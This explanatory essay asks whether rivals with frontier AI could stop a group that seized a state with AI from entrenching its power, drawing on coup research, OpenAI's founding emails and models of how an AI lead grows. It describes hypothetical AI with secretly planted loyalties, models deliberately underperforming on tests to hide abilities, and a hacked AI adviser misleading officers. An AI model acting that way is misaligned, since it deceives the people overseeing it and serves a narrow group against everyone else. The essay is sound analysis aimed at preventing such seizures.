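# Would rival holders of frontier AI stop a group that has seized power from consolidating it?

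## Seizure, consolidation and the rivals who might resist

In an AI-enabled seizure of power, a small group takes over a state, or gains power comparable to a state's, by using advanced AI in place of the soldiers and officials earlier plotters relied on. The fullest study of how this could happen is *AI-Enabled Coups* by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), a report from Forethought, a research group on AI strategy. They think AI that outperforms top human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence would put even established democracies at risk. Asked for a probability in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gave roughly 10% for the United States and called the number "very made up".

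Most writing on the subject is about preventing a seizure of power. It treats rivals with their own AI mainly as a safeguard, and so as a reason for governments to keep more than one AI project going. Much less has been written about what those rivals would do after a group had taken power, and the work on prevention does not settle the question. A company that suspects a plot can go to the courts, the regulators or the army before a seizure, but afterwards some or all of these may be under the plotters' control.

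### From seizure to entrenchment

In a seizure, a group takes control of a state, or of equivalent power, outside lawful procedure. Consolidation is the period afterward, when the group removes or absorbs the people who could still reverse the seizure. Entrenchment begins when nobody can realistically reverse the seizure.

Seizing power can take very few people. Davidson and colleagues note that sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Davidson favours the explanation in Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers fear a bloodbath among themselves and want to end up on the winning side, so each acts on what he expects the others to do. Plotters therefore try to make success look certain. They capture the radio station and announce that the army is behind them, or they call the top commanders into a room, declare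 that everyone present has agreed, and wait for nobody to object. A minority can win this way even when the majority privately dislikes the coup.

A takeover that rests on an expectation can also be reversed. Davidson's example, again from Ghana, is a military government that seized power but met such widespread dissatisfaction that it handed power back to a more democratic regime before it could entrench itself. The soldiers belonged to the society they ruled, and the country could not function unless the rest of society cooperated.

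AI could remove that check. With sufficiently powerful systems, Davidson told AXRP, a regime might replace the people who refuse to cooperate. Davidson and colleagues add that strikes and civil disobedience might become less effective, and that new rulers could in time replace even their own supporters. *Extreme power concentration*, a survey of the field on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that leaders used to need soldiers, who could refuse orders, and officials, who could stall, but that loyal AI agents would do neither.

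If that is right, the people best placed to reverse a seizure are those whose labour the group does not need and whose AI it does not control. This is an inference from work on preventing seizures. Consolidation is when rivals could make a difference, because before the seizure they may have nothing visible to oppose, and once the group is entrenched, opposition fails by definition. Nobody knows whether consolidation would last days or years.

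### What a rival would have to hold

A modern AI model consists of an enormous set of numbers, its weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. To train a model, a developer runs vast amounts of data through thousands of specialised chips, often for months, and adjusts the weights until the model performs well. Running the model, or inference, means using the finished weights to answer a question, write a program or steer a drone. The developer pays the huge cost of training up front. Inference costs less per task, but the cost continues for as long as the model is in use, because every working copy occupies chips.

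Compute means those chips and the data centres that house them. Frontier AI means the most capable general systems that exist at a given time. This includes unreleased systems, because developers use their best models internally for months before the public sees them.

Most developers of frontier AI keep the weights on their own servers and give customers access to the model over the internet. Customers can do a great deal with this access, but the developer can cut it off. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. Whoever has a copy and enough hardware can run the model without permission, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

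Groups with "enough hardware" to run a model can still differ greatly in power. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the largest AI company might command about 10²³ operations per second in 2030. Estimates of the computation in a human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. If AI matched people at that efficiency, the company could run between one million and ten billion copies, each working around the clock. A rival with identical weights and a thousandth of the chips could run between a thousand and ten million. Extra compute can also make each answer better. OpenAI's o1 model scored about 20% on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and about 80% when it had more computing time to spend on the problems. Publishing weights therefore spreads the model but not the means to use it at scale, which, as *Extreme power concentration* points out, still depends on a few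 chip companies and large cloud providers.

### Two ways to take a state

Davidson and colleagues describe three routes to a seizure. In the first, AI systems openly loyal to one leader replace soldiers and civil servants, leaving nobody in the chain of command who might refuse his orders. In the second, AI appears to serve its institution but secretly works for someone else. Since each generation of AI helps to build the next, a loyalty planted inside a company could eventually reach the systems that a military buys. In the third, a few people have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's, and use it to out-plan their opponents, hack automated forces or secretly build new ones. These routes can reinforce one another, as when a company's chief executive uses exclusive access to plant loyalties that no outside auditor is good enough to find.

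Two kinds of seizing group can take these routes, and they would leave rivals in quite different positions.

One is an AI company's executive who overpowers the state from outside. Davidson and colleagues imagine a company that automates its own research, replaces its employees and builds a vast base of factories and robots. When the government moves to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to make an army of tiny drones, uses them to neutralise key military and government officials, and declares himself acting head of state. Such an executive has exclusive access from the start. But he has no lawful claim to command the armed forces, so any loyalties he puts into military AI have to stay hidden, which Davidson sees as a serious technical hurdle. Someone might run a new test on stored weights five years later and find the evidence. Davidson also told AXRP that if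 another company's AI controls half the military, it becomes much less clear that the coup can succeed.

The other is a head of state who commands AI from inside the government. He can put all frontier development under a new agency on national security grounds and keep the best systems for himself and his circle. Or he can insist that military AI obey the commander-in-chief, as soldiers' equipment always has. He acts openly and can say that each step is lawful. Political scientists call the gradual version an executive coup, and Davidson models it on Venezuela, which was a healthy democracy for decades but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. It is hard to say exactly when such a seizure takes place, so consolidation may be well under way before anyone agrees that there is a seizure to reverse.

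Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, asked Davidson why other people would not use their own powerful AI to stop the plot. If the head of state has exclusive access to the most capable AI, they would fail because theirs is worse. If he relies instead on loyal AI throughout the government, they might have equally good systems but nowhere to deploy them, because the government owns the military robots and decides what software they run. An outsider's AI can analyse and recommend, but it has no legal authority to act. This complicates any hope that narrow gaps between developers would let rivals resist.

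The two cases can also overlap. In another Forethought scenario, the US government appoints a scientist to run its single national AI project. He secretly makes every later system loyal to himself, and when the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, he has combat robots surround the White House.

### Who might resist

A rival holder is any company, government or user, outside the group that seized power, that can run AI nearly as good as the best available.

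The closest rivals are other companies under the same government. By April 2025 only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and all three belong to American firms. If one company's chief executive seized power in Washington, the other two would have strong AI, expert staff and probably allies in what remained of the government. If the president seized power, the companies would be in a far weaker position, because their offices and many of their data centres would be within reach of his police, and he might have merged them into a national project long before.

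Foreign governments with their own AI developers, especially China, can act without the seizing group's permission. They have armies, territory and in some cases nuclear weapons. But they may not be interested in restoring constitutional government in another country.

Users of open-weight models might also resist. They include firms, universities, local governments, private citizens, and foreign states without a frontier developer. They are numerous and hard to round up, but each has little compute, and their models may trail the frontier by enough to weaken their resistance.

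Resources are now spread widely enough that no group would start out stronger than the rest of the world combined. Hadshar (2025) notes in *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%. But income is a poor guide to who could run a billion copies of a capable AI, and she describes the worry that AI would end this wide spread of resources.

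### What a check requires

These rivals can stop a group that has seized power from entrenching itself only if their AI is good enough to matter, they survive the group's first move, they are willing to act, and enough of them act together.

Rivals may not need AI as capable as the seizing group's to stop it from consolidating power. They only have to keep the outcome undecided, not conquer the group, and could do this by protecting their own networks, for instance, or by keeping soldiers and officials informed that others are still resisting. The relevant evidence is how long a follower takes to reach a capability the leader already has, how useful copied or published weights are, and how much compute the rivals could run them on.

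A rival that has caught up with the leader could still lose its data centres overnight. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a leading project could sabotage the training runs of those behind it, or even make their models secretly loyal to itself. A head of state might not need such methods if he can send officers to a rival's data centre. Whether rivals survive depends on who controls the computers and how quickly one holder could disable the others.

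Rivals who could resist the group may not be willing to. Davidson thinks a plotter could seize power with secret control of about 10% of military AI systems, if the other 90% default to inaction in a constitutional crisis. Companies and governments can also default to inaction, since a company may prefer a contract with the new regime and a foreign power may prefer a trade deal.

Even rivals who want to resist may each hold back because they do not know whether the others will move, a problem Singh describes among soldiers. Unlike officers in a barracks, foreign governments can at least confer out of the group's reach. A single great power with near-equal AI could do a lot alone, whereas thousands of people running open-weight models on rented chips would have to organise to have much effect.

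A group could disregard all four conditions if it had a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* to mean a lead in technology and other respects large enough to achieve complete world domination. Accounts of how a group could get so far ahead usually involve an intelligence explosion, a rapid speed-up of AI progress that begins when AI does the research that improves AI.

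Mateusz, who examined the idea at the research group Convergence Analysis, distinguishes it from merely being much more powerful. The United States was much stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but still failed to get its way. The people of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal, number in the tens or hundreds and have stone-age tools, yet they have driven off attempts at contact.

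These examples are weaker evidence than they seem. Mateusz is asking about domination without morally unacceptable harm, and people who have just taken a country by force may accept harm that an American government would not. He also acknowledges that nobody had much to gain on North Sentinel. Afghanistan and Iraq are more relevant, because American forces brought down the existing governments within weeks but then failed for years to consolidate control.

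A group also does not need a decisive strategic advantage to entrench itself in one country. According to Davidson and colleagues, outside powers could prevent leaders who control a single state from locking in their rule, but non-interference treaties might become permanent. In the interview, Davidson said that a dictator in a weaker country might likewise hold on indefinitely by striking a deal with a power like the United States, even though the larger power held most of the hard power.

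## The case that rivals would keep power divided

The hope that rivals would stop a group that has seized power depends on many people being able to use AI to plan campaigns, break into networks and design weapons. If only a few could, nobody else could match them. With wide access, Davidson and colleagues write, "different actors could keep each other in check", and a small group would still find it hard to take over a country. But they doubt that access will be wide. They expect the best AI to end up with fewer developers, and with fewer people inside each developer, so they want governments to protect wide access while it lasts.

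The arguments for keeping several AI projects, like most writing on the subject, are about preventing a seizure of power, but they are still the best available guide to what rivals might do after one.

### Why more than one project

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson apply the idea to proposals to merge the West's efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that could do nearly all the mental work people do. They think a merger would concentrate power in several ways. The merged project would have more resources and no Western competitor. Everyone else would get worse AI, because competition pushes companies to sell better systems sooner and for less. The project would also have closer ties to the government, because the US president can be more deeply involved in one project than in five.

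Merging rival AI projects would help someone plotting to seize power. The merged project's leaders could keep its best systems to themselves, because no competitor would force them to sell access. Fewer outsiders would have the skill and the motive to look for secret loyalties in the project's models.

Rules could do some of what competition does. The project might let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them, or accept a ban on political lobbying. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such rules would last, because a project that must compete to survive has less freedom to change course than one that merely follows a policy. Their argument should be stronger after a seizure, although they do not extend it that far. A group that controls the state can quickly repeal a rule, but it would have to shut down a rival company that has its own staff, chips and weights.

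They also suggest ways to stop the leading developer from pulling far ahead of the others. It could be made to sell cheap access to models close to its best, or to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computation used for its best one, where "effective" counts better algorithms as well as more chips. They think measures like these, done well, could make a decisive strategic advantage very unlikely. After a seizure the group would presumably stop the sales, but competitors that had already bought weights would still have them.

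Some critics of a single project also make a moral argument, comparing the project to the One Ring in *The Lord of the Rings*. They say most people behave decently partly because others of roughly equal power can push back. Someone with overwhelming power escapes that pressure, however good his intentions, and everyone else depends on his goodwill even if he treats them well. Having several projects would restore some of the pressure if their leaders did not collude.

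In a 2023 essay for the *Journal of Democracy*, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, proposed a planned form of divided power. A network of non-profit laboratories would be overseen by several countries, partly so that the effort would have no single point of failure.

### The founding of OpenAI

The fear of one person owning the most powerful AI is older than this literature, and it helped to create OpenAI. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Google owned the AI company DeepMind, and Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes Musk's 2016 complaint about DeepMind's "one mind to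 rule the world philosophy".

The founders soon met the same problem inside their own organisation. OpenAI (2024) published many of their emails during the lawsuit, and although it chose which ones to include, their wording is clear. By 2017 the founders had concluded that AGI would take billions of dollars and that they needed a for-profit company to raise the money. Musk wanted to run it. One of his associates reported that he would not accept less than 50 to 60% of the shares. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", though he expected this to change quickly and his influence to fall to a quarter on a board of sixteen.

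On 20 September 2017 Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to their co-founders Musk and Altman that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". Musk feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create such a dictatorship. Sutskever and Brockman shared that fear, so they thought it was a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose.

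Musk had told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, arguing that once the company was on track to AGI, it would matter far more than any individual in it. They also admitted that they had nearly let the issue of control go because they were content with their equity, and that Altman was the one who had held firm. Musk replied nine minutes later that discussions were over.

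Other emails from that summer show how easily people who set out to balance a leader come to want the lead themselves. In July Sutskever told Musk and Brockman that OpenAI needed to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". Brockman's outline of the path ahead ended with a government project at an unknown date.

Musk resigned as co-chair in February 2018. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm under its non-profit in 2019, and Musk started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. According to Fortune (2024), his lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's closeness to Microsoft undermined its original mission of open technology free from corporate influence. OpenAI says the 2017 talks ended because it refused to give him full control. According to Futurism, Sutskever led a briefly successful coup against Altman, apparently lost his own place at OpenAI the following spring, and founded a new venture devoted to safe AGI.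 Many like-minded safety staff also left, according to Hetzner and Ivanova (2025), because they worried that the company no longer cared enough about aligning AI with humanity's interests.

The founders never found a structure that satisfied them all, but their quarrels increased the number of developers and so accidentally created some of the division of power they had talked about. A merger or bankruptcy could end that division without anyone intending it.

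### Whether second-best AI is good enough

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues that a weaker AI can hold off a stronger one. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, superhuman AI arrives by 2027 and, in one of the two endings, wipes out humanity by 2030. Buterin (2025) disputes that ending in *My response to AI 2027*. He reasons that if the strongest AI can cover the world's forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with enough sensors, lamps and filters to reduce the harm from an engineered plague.

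He prefers defences that "armor the sheep" to a guardian that hunts down the wolves, because a powerful AI could take over the guardian and use it for attack. He also wants individuals to have AI that runs on their own machines and is loyal to them.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that a rival with trustworthy AI could foil any particular attack. But he expected power to have consolidated too far by then, and thought a six-month lead was probably too much to overcome. The stronger AI might think of something the defenders had missed, or sabotage their countermeasures. He would feel better if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier even during an intelligence explosion.

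Davidson replied in the same discussion that physical infrastructure takes years to build, so a six-month delay seemed fine. He added that Buterin's argument was a reason to oppose merging the projects. A follower six months behind has time to respond if the leader must build factories and fleets of drones to win, but if the leader can win by hacking and deception, the contest may be over in less than six months.

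These arguments concern AI that nobody controls, and some of them change when the opponent is a group of people. Kokotajlo also worried that a careful company would lose more than three months making its AI trustworthy, but against a human group, rivals could probably make do with AI no more trustworthy than the group's own. Sensors and air filters would not help much against such a group, because people who want to rule a country have little reason to kill everyone in it and can arrest or bribe the engineers who would install the defences.

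Buterin's optimism also depends on how fast AI grows. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, whoever is slightly ahead pulls further away. If capability doubles every *d* months and a follower trails by *L* months, the leader has 2^(*L*/*d*) times the follower's capability. With a lag of six months and a doubling time of six months, the leader is twice as capable. If the doubling time shrinks to one month and the lag stays at six, the leader is 64 times as capable. Buterin's worst case is a single discovery that lets its finder jump ahead and make all the later discoveries first.

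### What rivals would do after a seizure

Suppose the chief executive of one American company has taken power in Washington, and two other companies and a foreign government have AI a few months behind his. People who favor having several AI projects do not discuss what would happen after such a seizure, so each step a rival might take next has to be inferred from what they write about preventing one.

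Rivals would first have to find out what had happened. Hadshar and Davidson assert that independent developers are well placed to expose malpractice. But Davidson and colleagues warn that an auditor with weaker AI could miss a secret loyalty, and that a model could deliberately underperform on tests to hide its abilities. Some of what happened would be easy to establish once armed robots had surrounded a legislature, but it would be harder to learn how much support the group really had.

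In one scenario from Davidson and colleagues, most officers in a military rely on the same AI adviser. Plotters hack it so that it tells all the officers at once that the coup has broad support and is already complete. An officer with a second adviser from another developer could get a different answer. Davidson and colleagues recommend that militaries buy AI from several suppliers, mainly to guard against secret loyalties. The claim that a second supplier would also expose a bluff is an inference, but a fairly safe one, since plotters depend on everyone believing they have already won.

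Next, rivals would try to match the group's planning. Their AI could predict its moves, test its legal claims and look for weaknesses in its networks. Davidson and colleagues assert that shared access to such abilities makes a takeover hard. We might infer that it would also make consolidation hard, but this is less certain, because by then the group may have the government's intelligence files, telephone networks and data centres. A rival cannot make up for those by having an equally good model.

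Rivals would also try to protect whatever the group had not yet captured. Davidson and colleagues want developers and governments to use AI with powerful hacking abilities to find and repair weaknesses in critical systems before such AI becomes widespread. They note that if one developer's AI designs most of a military's systems, a few shared flaws might leave most of them open to attack. A rival could search for the same flaws and warn the operators. Extending the proposal to the period after a seizure is again an inference, and repairs would be harder by then because the people with access to install them may be taking orders from the group. In the discussion Kokotajlo started, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his pessimism about AI, argued that people rarely build defences in advance, and that even Covid-19 did not lead to massive investment in them.

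The last step, supplying the people still resisting, such as regional governments, courts and army units that refuse orders, has the least support. Buterin's proposal for AI loyal to individuals comes closest, and Hadshar and Davidson's point about access suggests that resisters would start with better tools if developers had been competing for their business. Neither describes anyone sending models, computing time or advice into a country whose capital a hostile group controls. A foreign government could do it, much as governments have long armed movements abroad. If the two American companies did it, the new regime would call it treason, and their staff would be living within its reach.

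### Racing and misuse

The main objection to this case is that having several holders of powerful AI creates its own dangers. A developer that fears being overtaken has a reason to neglect safety and to continue when it ought to pause. Hadshar and Davidson accept this, and note that racing also raises the risk of a coup, because guarding against one takes time and money.

They doubt that a merger would end racing. Teams inside one project can race each other, and regulation could slow several companies without combining them. Competition can also improve safety, since companies look for faults in each other's systems. Merging would pool the West's chips and perhaps lengthen its lead over China, giving it more time to be careful. But China might respond by merging its own projects, or by blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips, and a large merged project would probably be more bureaucratic.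 They cannot say which effect would be larger.

Having several projects also increases the risk of misuse, because there are more sets of weights to steal, and whoever gets hold of them could use them for terrorism or crime. A single project could have the government's best security, but it would also be a more tempting target. Hadshar and Davidson think a merger would probably reduce the number of groups able to steal weights, but would do less to stop China, which would try harder. The thieves most able to steal weights are not the people most likely to defend a constitution, so the chance that stolen weights would reach people who would resist a seizure of power is a poor reason to want weak security.

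They conclude that merging is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power, though they are very uncertain. This conclusion depends heavily on a premise they disclose, that the chance of disaster from AI pursuing its own goals is below 10%, which is lower than many others estimate. A reader who puts the chance closer to 50% could accept the rest of their reasoning and still prefer one careful project.

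On the other side of the argument, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a public-private project led by the United States with allies such as Britain, Japan and the Netherlands. The paper borrows its models from nuclear governance, and Belfield compares the project to the programme that built the F-35 fighter. Private developers would not be banned, but the newest chips would go to the joint project first, and perhaps eventually only to it, so companies that wanted to train the largest models would have to join.

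Belfield compares the allied project with private projects and a purely national one, ranking it first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness and resistance to misuse, second for security and last for feasibility. He acknowledges that it would reduce the number of projects from perhaps four to perhaps one, but argues that rising training costs are already concentrating frontier AI in a few companies. In response to this general argument, Hadshar and Davidson say that rising costs reduce the number of projects, but not necessarily to one. For example, if AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, a second developer could still make a profit.

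Both papers treat abuse of power by a small group as a serious danger, but they disagree about which checks would survive. Belfield relies on checks inside the project. He argues that allies and companies would demand to know what it was doing, and that a leader planning a surprise attack would struggle to win them over in secret. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would make a merged project respect its checks once it had enormous power. Belfield's own details make that question more pressing. He expects the American government to make the final decisions, puts the computers in the United States, and gives American national security agencies responsibility for securing them, so a president who meant to stay in power unlawfully would start with all three advantages.

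The allies could withdraw, and Belfield notes that they have bargaining power because the Netherlands, Taiwan and others supply essential parts of the chip industry. But building a separate project would probably take years. In the meantime, their options would depend on whether the original project gave member countries online access to its models or sent the weights to licensed companies and agencies in each country, which the plan leaves open. After a seizure in Washington, the new rulers could cancel online access within hours, but allies with the weights could still run frontier AI on whatever chips they had at home.

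## The case that rivals would be outgrown or taken over

Allies who held copies of the weights would have frontier AI only until the group in Washington built something better. People who doubt that rivals would be much of a check make two arguments. The first is that a small lead over other developers could grow until those developers' AI no longer mattered. The second is that a group that controls a government doesn't need a lead over the companies on its territory, because it can take them over.

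### How a short lead could widen

Bostrom gave the best-known version of the first argument in *Superintelligence*. He used "takeoff" for the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people in nearly every field, and asked whether the first project would finish its takeoff before a second had properly begun its own. That depends on the lag between the projects and on how long the takeoff lasts. If it lasts days or weeks, the first project almost certainly finishes alone. If it lasts decades, several projects probably go through it together. A takeoff of months or years could end either way.

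To judge how long the lag might be, Bostrom tabulated the years in which different countries acquired major weapons and space technologies. The United States and the Soviet Union came first and second in all of these races:

| Technology | First | Second | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 4 years |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 1 year |
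| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
| Person in space | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | Under a month |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 5 years |

Bostrom concluded that lags of a few months to a few years are typical, but these were lags between superpowers spending enormous sums to keep up with each other. The third country often took much longer. Britain became the third to test a fission bomb in 1952, but China did not become the third to put a person into orbit until 2003. If AI follows this pattern, a seizing group's closest rival might be months behind while most governments are years behind.

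None of these leads let the leader stop the follower. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, and the Soviet Union still built its own, with help from spies inside the American programme. But AI, unlike an atomic bomb, might help its owner design the next weapon faster.

Suppose two developers improve their AI at the same pace, one of them four months behind. The leader then builds AI that can take over its research, and its progress speeds up tenfold. By the time the follower reaches the same point four months later, the leader has made 40 months' worth of progress at the old pace. If the follower's research then speeds up tenfold too, it is still four months behind, but that gap contains ten times as much progress as before. According to a post on Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, there is a good chance that something like this would happen to today's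 leading companies, which are within a few months of one another. A company slightly ahead when AI matches human researchers could soon have AI vastly more powerful than its competitors'.

This arithmetic helps a group seizing power only if it can do something decisive before the follower catches up. If the speed-up ends because AI research runs into limits, the follower should reach the same limits about four months later.

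The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this contest in a draft paper on whether one superintelligence or several would shape the future. In their model, the leader wins if it can prepare an attack in less time than the follower's lag plus the time the follower needs to prepare a defence. If the lag averages 60, the attack 6 and the defence 3, all in the same unit and with modest uncertainty around each, the leader is almost certain to win. If the averages are 15, 30 and 3, its chance is about 0.3%. But if better AI then lets both sides prepare ten times faster while the lag stays at 15, the attack takes 3, the defence takes 0.3, and the leader wins easily. Faster preparation favours the leader even when it helps both sides equally, because the lag does not shrink.

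Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein write about AI systems that pursue their own goals, so applying the inequality to a human group is an inference. Doing so may also overstate the group's strength, because seizing a state warns everyone else. Foreign rivals could start building their defences that day instead of waiting until their own AI had caught up.

### Growth that favours the larger economy

Davidson applies similar reasoning to whole economies in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he calls speculative. Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years, and as long as they grow at the same percentage rate, their relative sizes do not change. After AGI, a country could spend its output on more AI and robots, which would produce more output to spend on still more of them. Its percentage growth rate would then rise as its economy grew.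 Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

A simple equation for such growth is

d*Y*/d*t* = *aY*^(1+φ)

where *Y* is output, *a* sets the overall speed and φ measures how strongly an economy's size feeds back into its growth. The percentage growth rate is *aY*^φ. When φ is zero, every economy grows at the rate *a* whatever its size. When φ is above zero, larger economies grow faster. Davidson draws his graphs with φ = 1, which gives

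*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *aY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is output at the start. Suppose *a* is 0.1 a year, the leader starts at 1.0 and the rival at 0.8:

| Year | Leader's output | Leader's growth rate | Rival's output | Rival's growth rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 10% | 0.80 | 8% | 1.25 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 20% | 1.33 | 13% | 1.5 |
| 9 | 10.0 | 100% | 2.86 | 29% | 3.5 |

The ratio then climbs steeply and passes 25 before the end of the tenth year, when the equation gives the leader infinite output. That is impossible, so the equation can describe only the period before shortages of energy, materials or something else slow growth.

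The rival in this example reaches the leader's starting size after two and a half years and stays two and a half years behind. As in the research race, the leader grows by more and more within that fixed delay. Davidson's own example is a country 50% larger than another, which puts it 14 years ahead at today's growth of about 3% a year. If growth accelerates until economies double every two years, those 14 years contain seven doublings, and the larger country ends up 128 times the size of the smaller one.

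The argument so far applies to countries that do not trade or learn from each other. If they trade, a group of them can grow like a single large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the countries that produce the other three quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or trading bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

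Davidson thinks the United States could reach that point if it led on AI. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900, and an eightfold rise in American output relative to everyone else's would give the United States about 72%. The comparison is loose, because Britain took four centuries and started from a very small share. Davidson notes that the United States and its allies already produce just over half of the world's output, but a group that had overthrown the American government could not count on keeping those allies.

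Cutting off trade would also hurt the leader, since no country makes everything it needs. Davidson imagines a break in trade that cuts output everywhere by two-thirds. He thinks a leader might accept that, because an economy that doubles every few weeks or months would soon recover.

Davidson takes most seriously the objection that followers can copy the leader. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, for example, included a graph that made similar systems much easier for others to build. Companies in the leading country would also want to sell abroad. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would probably earn the most by helping foreign firms. If they helped German firms build robots in Germany, for example, those firms would learn how to make them. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that made its own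 country richer. He doubts that the United States is coordinated enough to do so, and thinks that many Americans would object.

A coup could change that. Davidson suggests that a small group that had seized the country might try to outgrow the rest of the world, and that obedient AI running the government and the economy could give it enough control to stop the sales. His is one of the few discussions of what such a group would do with its lead after seizing power. If it did try to outgrow the world, rivals abroad would find it harder to keep up, because the group could quickly end the competition among American companies that would otherwise help them.

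Davidson tentatively concludes that the country leading on AI could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a large, well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying. He is unsure whether copying would let others keep up anyway. He also leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force. Critics point out that the American economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet Russia's nuclear weapons still prevent the United States from dictating to it.

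A leader might also make a temporary advantage permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that held 90% of world output for a while could in that time claim most of the energy and materials in the solar system, leaving its rivals much less to grow with even after they matched its technology. Davidson is unsure whether a country with 60% of world output could take more than 60% of those resources, especially if others saw what it was doing.

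### Whether followers could keep copying

In the long online argument that followed the essay, a critic who had worked on *AI 2027* replied that leaks, spying and imitation happen at human speed. To copy a foreign product, engineers have to buy it, take it apart, work out how its makers built it and change their own factories. If the leader's progress speeds up a hundredfold and those steps take as long as ever, the copy is obsolete before it reaches the market.

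The critic also expected leaks and spying to dry up once AI replaced human researchers. Only a very small circle of people would know the important secrets, and a human spy could not get a job in a company staffed by AI. Stopping AI systems from leaking would be easier than stopping an industry full of people, and rivals with weaker AI would find it harder to hack the leader.

Davidson agreed that there would be less spying and hacking, but suspected that most technology spreads through sales and publications. He also argued that if AI makes inventing a hundred times faster, it should speed up copying about as much, because people copying a technology start with clues. The critic answered that this assumes both sides have similar AI. This assumption turned out to be the real disagreement, because Davidson had been picturing a Europe that could buy American or Chinese AI nearly as good as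 the best.

Davidson then estimated that in an intelligence explosion as fast as the one in *AI 2027*, a six-month lag might equal a millionfold difference in effective computation, or perhaps the leader having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much cleverer. He conceded that Germany, relying on Chinese AI that far behind, might copy too slowly to catch up. But once the gains from better software slowed, Germany would have AI about as good as the leader's and could still catch up if building the new factories and robots took many more years. The critic expected the factories to come much sooner.

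The critic then argued that even a small country could outgrow the world, provided nobody attacked or blockaded it. In the first example, Israel had a six-month lead and 5% of the world's compute, while the United States had more than ten times as much compute. The critic immediately withdrew this example because the United States would use its extra compute to catch up quickly. In the revised example, Israel already had superintelligence and the United States needed another six months to build it. At a hundred times the normal pace, six months would bring 50 years of progress, and the critic thought that a 20-year lead in military technology had arguably been enough for a small country to beat a large one.

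The abandoned version is more useful to rivals than its replacement. A follower with much more compute may be able to catch up in software, so a group that has seized power is most likely to keep its lead over foreign developers if it also has most of the chips.

They also disagreed about companies that are hard to replace. ASML, a Dutch firm, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Davidson thought ASML could refuse to sell without a large share of the profits, or wait six months and do business with the follower. The critic thought the leader could buy ASML, bribe its staff or steal its designs. Davidson replied that such firms keep their secrets offline and in their employees' heads, and that rebuilding what they do would take many months. He thought the leader's biggest advantage would be the possibility of sabotaging every other project and so keeping its monopoly for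 years.

An AI company acting alone would have a harder task than a country. Davidson puts the world's productive physical capital, such as factories and machines, at about $400 trillion. In his essay he supposes that a company with a monopoly on frontier AI acquires $1 trillion of it and has nine months before someone catches up. To outgrow the rest of the world in that time, the company would have to double its factories and robots every month, since nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. Davidson had estimated a doubling time of about a year soon after AGI, so he bet against the company. After the online discussion he still bet against it, but he thought its chances were better because by the end of an intelligence explosion its AI would be much more capable than the first AGI.

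The company would also need its own government not to intervene. An executive who had already seized that government would not face this obstacle and would start with a whole country's factories.

### When a lead feeds itself

Davidson leaves open whether copying would outpace a leader's growth. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, models when it would. Sytsma uses the title's term for a lead that keeps widening by itself, where a follower can no longer restore the balance in time. This differs from Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, because a much richer country may still be unable to force others to obey.

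The model has two economies, a leader and a follower. It tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it and in how much hardware they have. The leader gets a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, after which its special advantages fade. When hardware is plentiful, two equations then determine whether the gaps close:

d*x*/d*t* = λ₁*x* + β*z*

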